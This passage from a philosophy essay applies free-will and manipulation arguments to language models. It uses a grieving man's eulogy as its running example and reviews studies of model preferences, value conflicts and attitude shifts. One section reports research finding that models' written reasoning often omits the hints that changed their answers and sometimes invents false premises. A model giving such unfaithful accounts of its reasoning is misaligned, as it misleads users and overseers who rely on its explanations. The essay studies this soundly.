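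Cohen then follows Pereboom's sequence, replacing the neuroscientists' immediate influence with early programming, then with a community's training, and finally with ordinary determinism. He finds no relevant difference in what Betty believes across these cases, and concludes that nobody who believes in determinism can deliberate rationally. To deliberate rationally, he says, a person must not believe that she is not the source of her action, in a sense of "source" that determinism rules out. He thinks moral responsibility requires being a source in the same sense, so his argument and Pereboom's succeed or fail together.

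Caruso defends deliberation compatibilism but accepts Pereboom's conclusion about blame, so he has a particular reason to separate the two arguments. He replies that Betty differs from Alex because whichever button she presses, she will press it as a result of her own decision, while no decision of Alex's affects the billiard table.

Cohen considered making an exception for an agent's own decisions but found it ad hoc, though he did not expect his opponents to agree. Caruso does not think it is ad hoc. He thinks deliberation requires only *weak* sourcehood, which means that the causes of an action pass through the agent's own decision-making and the action results from her decision. He thinks free will requires *ultimate* sourcehood, which rules out determination by factors beyond the agent's control. Betty can deny that she is an ultimate source while thinking that she is a weak one, so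 Caruso concludes that she can deliberate in all four cases.

He is right that deliberating and deserving blame may require different kinds of control, as the case of children suggests. But his verdict on Betty is hard to accept. Her judgement about the buttons will have no effect on the decision she makes, so forming a judgement in order to decide is pointless. Similarly, van Inwagen's man cannot open a locked door by preferring the garden.

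A deliberation compatibilist could instead agree with Cohen about Betty and revise the efficacy condition to require a deliberator to think that her judgement makes some difference to what she will do in the conditions she actually expects. A smoker who doubts her willpower can pass, because deciding to stop at least improves her chances. An ordinary determinist also passes, because determinism does not imply that people's judgements make no difference. Betty fails, but she would pass if a community had trained her to judge carefully and act on her judgement, even if the training determined what she would judge.

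Cohen's objection to soft-line replies is that it cannot matter whether a conscious intention lies behind the influence on Betty. If it did matter, she could start deliberating once she learned that the neuroscientists were unconscious zombies, which seems absurd. But this reply does not depend on anyone's intentions. A natural mood swing that Betty expected to override her judgement would be just as bad for her deliberation as the neuroscientists' influence.

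### Training compared with manipulation

Developers shape a language model more thoroughly than any community shapes a child. Suppose a man shows a model the eulogy he has written for his brother and asks whether it is good. It is heartfelt, but one story will embarrass the widow. Honesty is a reason to tell him so, but he is grieving and the funeral is tomorrow, so kindness is a reason to offer only praise. The model advises him to cut the story. Its developers rewarded it for both honesty and tact, so they produced the competing dispositions and, at least indirectly, the balance between them.

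Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, argues that AI systems have no agency, partly because people set their "intentions" from outside. He adds that any variation in their outputs comes from random settings that developers chose to build in. But an outside origin isn't enough to rule out agency. Diana gave Ernie his intentions too, and he still deliberates and acts. Even Pereboom treats Plum as an agent, though he denies that Plum is responsible.

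The table compares a newly trained model with the human cases.

| Agent | What did the makers or manipulators aim at? | Did they override earlier values? | Do they intervene during the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plum in the first case | One decision | They briefly strengthened a tendency he already had | Yes |
| Beth | A new set of priorities | Yes | No |
| Ernie | An event thirty years later | No, he had none | No |
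| Newly trained language model | General tendencies, such as honesty and tact | No, it had none | No |

A network starts out as random numbers, which do not amount to values, so its first training overrides no values. Mele's negative requirement therefore counts no more against the model than against Ernie. But developers train models in stages, and a later stage can weaken a tendency that an earlier one produced. If a company retrained its candid model to flatter grieving customers, the change would look more like what happened to Beth, provided the earlier model had values to lose.

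Fischer and Ravizza's positive requirement is harder for a model to meet. Training responds to what a network does, as adults respond to a child, but it changes the network's weights directly and can work whether or not the network comes to represent itself as an agent. Developers can also train a model to describe itself as the author of its answers. That description would be evidence of taking responsibility only if it depended on information the model had about its own workings. If rewards for saying such things were enough to produce it, it would be more like the implanted self-image.

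Training also differs from an ordinary upbringing because developers can repeat it. They can test a model on requests like the grieving man's, and if they dislike the answers, they can return to a saved version and train it differently. If the developers would have retrained any version that praised the eulogy without reservation, their preferences help explain why the released model is candid.

This gives the developers a large share of responsibility for the advice, but it does not follow that the advice is any less the model's. A man who deliberately raises his son to steal is to blame for the thefts, but the son may be fully to blame too. Fischer's point about John and Mary also applies here, because the developers' wishes do not change how the finished model handles the eulogy.

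Developers have far less foresight than Diana. She planned a single event and knew that it would happen, while they aim at general tendencies and often have to test a model to find out what they have produced. A version of Pereboom's first case is also possible, since researchers can alter a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Buckareff's objection to direct manipulation might apply to that, but not to training that ended before the man asked his question.

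Pereboom could say that none of these differences matters, because factors beyond the model's control produced its answer. That position is consistent, but if determinism is true, the same applies to a human friend of the grieving man. So it gives no reason to think that training makes a choice less free than an ordinary childhood does.

### List and Martela on AI systems as choosers

A system's design or training matters here only if the system is an agent. List thinks an AI system has free will if it is an intentional agent with alternative possibilities and causal control. In his view, successfully explaining a system's behaviour in these terms is evidence that it has these capacities, but doesn't give the system those capacities, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give her the ability.

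One doubt is whether language models have beliefs or goals at all. A model may give inconsistent answers to different users, and its training rewards predicting text rather than believing truths. List cites a reply by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, who argue that accurate beliefs might be very useful for predicting text, so training could produce them as a by-product. He also cites a 2023 study by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found internal units in language models that reliably encode places and times. These units count against Rehak's claim that AI systems have no internal representation of anything, though they do not show that a model has beliefs.

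Under List's condition of causal control, a goal controls an action if the system would not have performed the action without the goal, and would still have performed it in similar circumstances with the goal. Suppose the model would not have advised cutting the story without the goal of sparing the widow, and with that goal would have given much the same advice about a slightly different eulogy. Then the goal explains the advice better than the network's numbers do, because many other settings of those numbers would have produced the same advice.

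List would attribute free will to a system only when treating it as a choosing agent explains it clearly better than the alternatives do. He thinks this can happen when a system is so complex that other explanations are not feasible in practice. He therefore does not attribute free will to every program that compares options. McCarthy attributed a simple kind of free will to a chess program, but List points out that one can describe such a program as a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next, without mentioning goals or choices. A thermostat is similarly easy to explain without saying that it "wants" the room to be warmer.

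This rule works well for the thermostat but is less convincing for chess programs. Some now use large neural networks, and nobody can trace a move through all the calculations. The practical explanation is that the program was protecting its king. By List's rule, such a program might have free will about chess moves while an older program, which chooses in much the same way, has none. He can accept this, since he thinks that free will comes in degrees and that some agents have a very narrow range of choices. But he also wants a system's capacities to be real and independent of the observer, and which explanations are feasible depends on who is explaining.

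Another objection is that AI systems do nothing until someone tells them to. Sven Nyholm concludes from this that people should see such a system as collaborating with the humans who start and supervise it, not as acting on its own. List replies that a system can have free will during the periods when it is choosing, and compares its inactive periods to an animal's hibernation. He also imagines a military drone with the long-term task of watching a coastline, which has to respond to threats that nobody defined in advance. List's reply seems right, since a doctor who treats only the patients who come to her still decides how to treat them.

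Frank Martela (2025) goes further than List, who mainly wants to provide a framework. Martela applies the same three conditions to agents built on language models, such as Voyager, which explores the computer game Minecraft and sets its own tasks. He argues that people cannot make sense of Voyager's behaviour without supposing that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that such agents have "functional free will", as distinct from physical free will. List objects to this distinction because it suggests that functional free will is a lesser kind. In his view, free will is always a feature of agents, not of the physical systems that make them up.

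The disagreement is partly about words, and it does not resolve the difficulty with agential possibility. Someone may still ask whether the model could have praised the eulogy given the same weights, the same request from the man and the same random draws.

### Keshet on sampling and choosing

Language models usually answer partly at random, so the model might praise the eulogy if the man asked again. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that this variation is choice, because "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". The luck objection to libertarianism rests on the same idea.

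But the random draw is only the last step, and the probabilities behind it already depend on the man's grief, the date of the funeral and the story about the widow. Developers can also set the software to take the most probable fragment every time. The answer would then involve no chance, but someone could still ask whether the calculation behind it was a way of choosing. So randomness is not what would make the model an agent, and compatibilists already thought the same about people.

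Keshet mainly argues that only an agent who can make commitments can be responsible. Making commitments requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own. A state has intentionality if it is about something. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature, but only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, whereas someone who thinks she sees a dog in the yard when there is none is *mistaken*, because her thought means something to her. Keshet thinks a language model's outputs are like the thermometer's reading.

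One reason Keshet gives is that training teaches a network statistical patterns in language, with no regard for meaning or truth. He says developers do not use sampling in training, which is true of the first stage but not usually of later training with rewards. A model that has learned how people usually write can also learn from rewards that certain replies work better with people or solve more problems. Keshet can answer that a reward does not give a reply any meaning *for the model*. But since he allows that physical processes may produce intrinsic intentionality in people, a description of the model's calculations is not enough to rule it out in the model.

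His point about commitment is harder to answer. A model may argue in one conversation that people should keep their promises and in another that they may break them, without having to reconcile the two. It could tell our grieving man to cut a story and tell the next user that a similar one is perfect. People are inconsistent too, and Johansson and Hall's participants defended choices they had not made. But a person can usually remember what she said, and other people can hold her to it. Bratman's policies belong to an agent because they connect what she does at different times, while many conversations with a model are connected only by the tendencies that training gave it.

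Within a single conversation, a model can refer to, defend or withdraw its earlier advice. Keshet regards this as an imitation of commitment. He also thinks that models fail the compatibilists' test, because statistical correlations govern what they do and they do not recognise reasons. But Anscombe's answer to C. S. Lewis applies here too, since a process can follow statistical patterns and also respond to reasons. Researchers can test whether a model's answer would change if the funeral were next month, and whether it would change for the right reasons.

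### Ties that an AI system cannot settle by reasons

If candour and kindness favour different replies about equally, the model has to choose between them in some other way. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, argue that an agent facing a tie can create a new reason through an act of will, much as Chang thinks Ana can by committing to her father. They regard this ability as a hallmark of agency and argue that AI systems lack it, because the ways these systems currently break ties do not create reasons.

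They are right about simple tie-breaking. A program that takes the first option on a list or draws a random number is only picking, like the shopper with her forty cans.

It is less clear what would count as creating a reason. Suppose the model could keep notes between conversations, and it wrote down that it would put candour first when a third person might get hurt and followed this rule for years. The rule would affect its later choices much as a commitment affects a person's. Swanepoel and Corks could say the model is only following an instruction it happened to produce. But Chang has a similar problem with Ana, because it is hard to say what her commitment adds to a stable policy. Anyone who thinks a commitment *is* a stable policy has no reason to deny that an AI system could make one.

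A model could also fail this test and still make choices. Most choices are not ties, and an animal that never creates a reason can still act for the reasons it has. Swanepoel and Corks claim only that AI lacks this one feature of agency.

### What Anthropic hopes for in Claude

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values and behaviour that the company Anthropic intends for its Claude models. They hope that Claude's training can be compatible with its choices being its own, and in support they point out that everyone's character comes from somewhere. They have in mind a freedom in which Claude's actions and attitudes coherently and rationally express who it is, in a way that it endorses.

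This idea of freedom is compatibilist and close to Frankfurt's. Like his, it does not require an agent to have made its own character, so Ernie would also count as free. The remark that everyone's character comes from somewhere is a good answer to people who think training alone rules out ownership. It doesn't answer Pereboom, who agrees that ordinary people are in the same position and concludes that they are not free either.

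Endorsement is also hard to use as evidence because the document helps to produce it. Anthropic uses the document at several stages of training, and Claude models use it to write example conversations and rank possible responses, which become further training data. Training could therefore explain a model's stated agreement with the document whether or not the document's values are good. Askell and colleagues accept this and do not treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that they have got things right.

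Kane thinks people have some responsibility for their own characters. This applies less clearly to models that help produce the training data for later models, because a later model is probably not the same agent as the one that wrote its data, and the earlier model's values also came from training.

Human upbringing raises a similar problem, since parents who teach a child to value honesty also teach her to approve of valuing it. Her approval is better evidence that the value is her own if she has met good arguments against it and could have changed her mind. A comparable test for the model that advised the grieving man would be whether it can recognise when candour is a mistake, including in cases its developers did not anticipate.

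### Deciding, free will and responsibility

Suppose the advice was a mistake. The story was the brother's favourite, his widow would have loved to hear it, and the man regrets cutting it. This raises three different questions: whether the model *decided* to recommend the cut, whether it had *free will* in doing so, and whether it is *morally responsible*. Of the philosophers in the table, only List and Keshet discuss AI systems. The other two rows extend the philosophers' views to this case.

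| View | Did the model decide? | Did it have free will? | Is it morally responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Yes, if the best explanation of the advice treats it as a choice | Yes, if its goals also controlled the advice | Only if it is also capable of moral thought |
| Caruso | Yes, if the advice came from decision-making of its own | No | It deserves no blame, and neither would a person |
| Fischer and Ravizza | Yes, if it is an agent at all | They ask about control, and do not require leeway | Only if the process responds to reasons, including moral ones, and is the model's own |
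| Keshet | No | No | No |

List separates free will from responsibility because he thinks some animals have free will without being morally responsible. A great ape can choose between alternatives and control what it does, but it largely lacks moral thought, so blaming it would be a mistake. He also separates free will from consciousness, so on his view the model could have free will without having any experiences, although some philosophers think that only conscious beings can be agents.

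A model can produce moral arguments, which an ape cannot, so the requirement of moral thought may be a less obvious obstacle to responsibility for the model than for the ape. Keshet's doubts matter most here. If the model only imitates moral reasoning and could not regard a principle as binding on itself, it is no more open to blame than the ape. If it really weighs the widow's feelings, it is closer to being responsible but may still not have taken responsibility in Fischer and Ravizza's sense.

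Keshet thinks responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use these systems. Most of the other views can agree that the developers are responsible, even if the model decided freely. The developers chose what to reward, could have tested how the model responds to grieving people, and can retrain it. The man, too, could have asked his sister-in-law about the story before he cut it.

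## Experiments on choice and stated reasons in language models

The man with the eulogy sees only one answer, so he can't tell whether the model weighed candour against kindness. Researchers can learn more by putting the same request to a model thousands of times and changing one consideration at a time. Each of their experiments from 2025 and 2026 bears on a narrower condition than free will as a whole, such as whether a system has goals or whether its goals control what it does.

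### Whether a model's choices fit one ranking

If a model has goals, it should prefer some outcomes to others, and its preferences should be consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this on 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each model saw two at a time and had to choose between them by answering "A" or "B". In most experiments, the researchers asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two outcomes.

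They then looked for a set of *utilities*, numbers for how much the model values each outcome, that would predict its answers. Since a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, they let each utility vary around an average μ with a variance σ². The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. Suppose a kayak has an average utility of 1, a horse has an average of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the kayak about 84 per cent of the time.

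The larger the model, the better such utilities predicted its answers. A model's preferences form a cycle if, for example, it prefers a kayak to a horse, a horse to a parrot and a parrot to a kayak. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of options formed a cycle. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles in a quarter of triples.

By themselves, these results are weak evidence for List's first condition, intentional agency, because a program that always chose the alphabetically first outcome would have no preference cycles either. Two other findings are harder to explain by such a simple rule. Larger models valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. And when Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the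 highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

The best models in that study date from 2024. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used to fit them. So newer models show this coherence too, at least when asked in this way.

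### Neutral answers and the order of options

In the most disputed result of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the question format had produced this ranking because it had no option for "no preference". When they asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose the midpoint in every comparison.

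Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers depend largely on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that a model may deny any such preference when asked directly, but they trusted the forced choices more. Both results could be right about GPT-4o. An employer may sincerely say that nationality doesn't matter and still tend to favour one nationality when two applicants tie. On Frankfurt's view, the employer's denial might even be a better guide to where he stands than his tendency is. But a model's neutral answer would have the same authority only if it expressed a motive the model endorses, and it could be just another trained answer.

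Like GPT-4o, other models often gave neutral answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". On questions about their general preferences, each model gave neutral answers between 48.2 and 100 per cent of the time. Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70 per cent of the time.

The difference between those two answers matters for choices that reasons leave unsettled. Mazeika and colleagues treat all such cases as indifference. For example, when GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They infer that always answering "A" expresses indifference, and they count it as an even split between the options. For many models, counting it this way made the utilities better at predicting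 their other choices, which supports the inference.

But "indifferent" could mean that the model values the two options equally, or that it ranks neither above the other for some other reason. The small-improvement argument provides a test. If GPT-4o valued $3,000 and the car equally, it should take the money once the sum rises to $3,100. If it still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100 and $4,000, its options would be more like Ana's two jobs than like two identical cans of soup. The formula cannot represent such a case separately, since it would treat these answers as random variation in the utilities.

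Some order effects are simply a bias toward one position. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the small model Llama 3.2 3B always preferred the first option, so it was not weighing the options at all. Averaging over both orders would make its preferences look perfectly balanced. The larger Llama 3.3 70B also favored the first option, but less strongly, and GPT-4o showed little or no such bias.

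Larger models are still sensitive to presentation in other ways. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all now old. Reversing the order of the possible answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its words, often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

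*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one utility, measured in money, can fit a model's answers to several kinds of question at once, which is a stricter test than predicting left-out pairs. It concludes that the answers are not self-consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile such failures with the coherence that Mazeika and colleagues found. A model might have several rankings, each coherent in itself. A person could likewise rank jokes one way by how funny they are and another way by how suitable they are for a funeral. If models are like this, a change of wording may change which consideration determines the answer, but that would not show that the model chose the consideration.

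### Preferences that do not improve the work

A model's ranking of outcomes might affect only its answers to questions about the ranking. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with four writing tasks: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work won. The model had ranked this outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. Three other language models then judged which piece of writing was better, without seeing what was at stake.

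The model did not write better for the outcomes it preferred, as it should have if its preferences motivated its work. The researchers also tried other changes to the instructions to check that the judges could detect differences in quality.

| Version tested | Compared with | How often the judges preferred the version tested |
|---|---|---|
| Success funds an outcome the model ranks highly | Success funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
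| The model is urged to make an effort | No urging | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Success funds something harmful | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

Even with 8,400 pairs of texts, the first figure is not reliably different from the 50 per cent expected by chance. Offering a more valuable outcome didn't help either. The models wrote no better when they were told they could save 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. The results also didn't change when the models could reason before writing their essays.

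This tests List's condition of causal control and bears on the difference between normative and motivating reasons. A model that ranks saving lives highly seems to treat it as a reason in favour of writing well. But the writing would have been much the same without that reason, so the reason did not motivate it. The models were not already doing their best, since urging them to make an effort improved their work. In this they differ from a careful surgeon, who already does her best and so would operate no better if a donor promised money to her favourite charity.

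The models may not have believed in the sponsor. Against this, their work got worse when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so they did not ignore the promise altogether. But the researchers had picked harms that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the wording alone might have triggered the trained response. The researchers also used language models as judges, and cost kept them from testing the strongest systems of the time.

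Despite this result, models' preferences may still control some of their behavior. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Advising someone where to give money is close to saying which cause one prefers. Working harder for a preferred cause is a different kind of action, and so far only instructions and similar cues have reliably produced it. Instructions can also completely determine a model's choices. When researchers in the willingness-to-pay study had Gemini 3.1 Pro play a student looking for the cheapest stay, price alone predicted its choices.

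### Trading one value against another

The request about the eulogy sets one of the model's values against another. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic and other organisations, created many such conflicts. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's computing costs.

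The researchers gave more than 300,000 of these requests to 12 models, five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI. Claude 4 Opus scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the 12 scores for whichever value divided the models more. If six models scored 6 and the other six scored 3, the disagreement would be 1.5, the level the researchers counted as high. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 requests, and most models diverged substantially on more than 70,000.

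One user asked for a letter in their late father's voice on what would have been his birthday, with his nickname for them and his favourite sayings. Three Claude models declined to write as the father and offered comfort instead, unlike most of the other models. Honesty about who is speaking and kindness to a grieving person both matter here, and differences in training led the models to respond differently.

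Where the models disagreed, Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. So when there are reasons on both sides, a model usually chooses according to leanings it got from training rather than at random. These leanings show up across many requests, much as a person's character does.

Zhang and colleagues checked the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's document describing how its models should behave. They took 1,000 of the requests on which these models disagreed most. In 5.1 per cent, all five answers seemed to break the rules or come close, compared with 1.1 per cent of random requests. Some of the rules conflicted, so perhaps no answer could have satisfied them all. In 17.9 per cent of the 1,000 requests, all five answers passed despite their differences. This resembles Raz's picture, in which reasons make several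 options eligible and something else selects among them. In a model, that something else seems to be whatever leanings its training produced.

The study is less informative about reasons-responsiveness. It mainly compares different models facing the same reasons, while Fischer and Ravizza's test depends on what one agent would do if its reasons changed. A model that put honesty first whatever was at stake would look just as distinctive in these results as one that weighed each case.

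The scoring is another weakness. One model assigned all the scores for the values, and the three models that judged whether answers followed OpenAI's rules often disagreed. Their agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the apparent differences in character may therefore come from how a scoring model interpreted the answers. Newer models have also replaced all 12 that were tested, and their leanings may be different.

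### Attitudes after an apparently free choice

People sometimes change their opinions to fit what they have just done. In a standard experiment, people write an essay against their own view. Their opinions usually move further towards the essay if they think they chose to write it than if someone ordered them to. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains this by the discomfort of having freely said something one does not believe. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are or even more so* (2025) describes how Mahzarin Banaji and Steven Lehr adapted this procedure for a language model.

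In two preregistered studies, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025, *Kernels of Selfhood*) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and measured its attitude to him. Its attitude moved towards the position it had argued, and the shift was much larger when the researchers gave it the illusion of choosing which essay to write. They conclude that GPT-4o has something that functions like a human sense of self, but they leave open how closely the process behind the shift resembles the one in people who change their minds.

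A model that has just written a page of praise for Putin may rate him highly simply because the praise is still in the text it is continuing. This could explain why its attitude shifted, but not why the shift was larger when the model was given an apparent choice, since the essay is present in both conditions.

The offer of a choice is also part of the text the model reads, however. GPT-4o learned from human writing, in which people who choose to praise someone usually like him more than people who praise him under orders. A model that had learned this pattern would rate Putin higher after apparently choosing to praise him, even if it did not regard the essay as its own. An experiment could test this by showing the model the same essay and offer of a choice but attributing both to somebody else. If the model then rated Putin just as highly, the result would reflect what writers in general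 tend to believe.

The experiment bears on whether a system attributes its actions to itself. Keshet requires this self-attribution for responsibility, and it resembles Fischer and Ravizza's idea of taking responsibility. The experiment does not show that GPT-4o chose its essay freely, because it was designed to give only the illusion of choice. People in the choice-blindness experiments also came to prefer faces they had not chosen. In both cases, the information that a choice had been made apparently changed the attitude. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result may not hold for models that reason at length before answering.

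### Stated reasons and the reasons that made a difference

Many newer models, called reasoning models, write out their working at length before they answer, which can look like a record of deliberation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how complete this record is. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025.

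The design solves a problem that arises with people. If Ana says she went home for her father's sake, nobody can rerun her decision without her fear of failing abroad. Chen and colleagues could remove the hint and see the answer change, which gave them good evidence that the hint had affected it. On Davidson's view, a motivating reason must be a cause of the action. The experiment therefore tested whether the models' stated reasons included the considerations that influenced their answers, and often they did not.

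But an explanation can leave out a cause without giving a false reason. Someone who hears a colleague's answer may check it, find a good argument for it and report only the argument. The colleague's answer led her to the argument, but the argument may still be her reason for accepting the answer. This defence is less plausible when the hint points to a wrong answer and the model constructs a bad argument for it. The hints were also simple enough to use without any written working, so the results may not carry over to problems that a model can solve only by writing out its working.

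Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity before it starts writing. They do this by training a *probe*, a simple formula for predicting something from that activity. Mazeika and colleagues used probes to predict how much a model valued an outcome from its activity while it processed a description of that outcome, and the probes worked better in larger models. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Kyle Cox and colleagues used probes that often predicted a model's final answer from its activity just before it began reasoning. When they shifted the activity towards the other answer, the model changed its answer in more than half of the cases, sometimes generating false premises to support the new one.

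In those cases the written reasoning looks like a justification for an answer the model was already likely to give. The intervention is stronger evidence of this than a successful prediction, because it shows that the early activity influences the answer and that the reasoning can change to fit. Prediction alone would not be enough. Ana's sister can predict, before Ana has finished deliberating, that Ana will go home, and Ana's deliberation can still be what leads her to go. Many answers did not switch, so the intervention does not show that the reasoning never matters.

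Deliberative efficacy depends on whether the answer would have been different if the reasoning had come out differently. Khan and colleagues have some relevant evidence from a simulated hiring task, in which models compared cover letters written to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models gave their ratings immediately in one condition and had to explain themselves first in the other. Explaining first changed the ratings significantly on three of the six cultural dimensions. So writing out reasons can affect what a model concludes, though the change might come from the request for an explanation and not from the merits of any reason the model found. A more direct test would be to alter a reason halfway through the written reasoning and see whether the conclusion changes to match.

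### What repeating the same prompt can show

Experimenters can nearly replay a language model's choice, though not a person's, by loading the same weights and sending the same words. Suppose they send the man's eulogy 1,000 times, and the model advises cutting the story in 600 runs and offers only praise in the other 400. This looks like the thousand replays of Ana's decision.

The runs show that the weights and the request together leave both answers possible, but not that anything was undetermined. The software usually gets its random draws from a formula that turns a starting number into a random-looking sequence. If the starting number is the same and the machine does its arithmetic in exactly the same way, the answer is the same every time. The two possible answers appear only in a description that leaves out the starting number, like the fork in List's example of agential possibility.

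The runs also do not show that the model controlled which answer it gave. The 600 and the 400 differ in their random draws and in what followed from them, so the luck objection applies here too. Keshet is right that such variation does not make the model the author of its answer.

Repetition becomes more useful when researchers also change the reasons. If 900 runs advised the cut when the funeral was next month, but only 20 did when the story embarrassed nobody, the model would be responding to considerations that matter. If its advice changed as much when the man reworded the same question, it would be responding to something else. Both comparisons require repeated runs, because a single answer to each version could differ by chance.

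Averages can hide the difference between these cases. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* describes a design that would reveal it. Each model sees every pair of items in four wordings and in both orders, with several runs of each combination. Ten runs of each would give 80 answers per pair. If 40 favour each item, the model might have split five to five in all eight combinations, which would suggest that it has no settled preference. Or it might have chosen whichever item came first all 80 times, which would suggest that it ignored what the items were. Even a real split takes many runs to measure, because a model that is equally likely to give either answer has about a 17 per cent chance of giving a particular one at least seven times in ten runs.

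With reasoning models, chance also enters long before the answer. An early random draw might decide whether the reasoning turns first to the widow's embarrassment or to the man's grief, and the advice may depend on which comes first. Dennett and Mele suggested a similar place for chance in human decisions. Researchers can stop a model at any point in its reasoning and continue it many times from there, which nobody can do with Ana. If 60 per cent of continuations recommend the cut before a certain sentence and 95 per cent do so after it, that sentence made the recommendation much more likely. Researchers could then see whether the sentence contained a good reason, though the draw that produced it would still not have been made for a reason.
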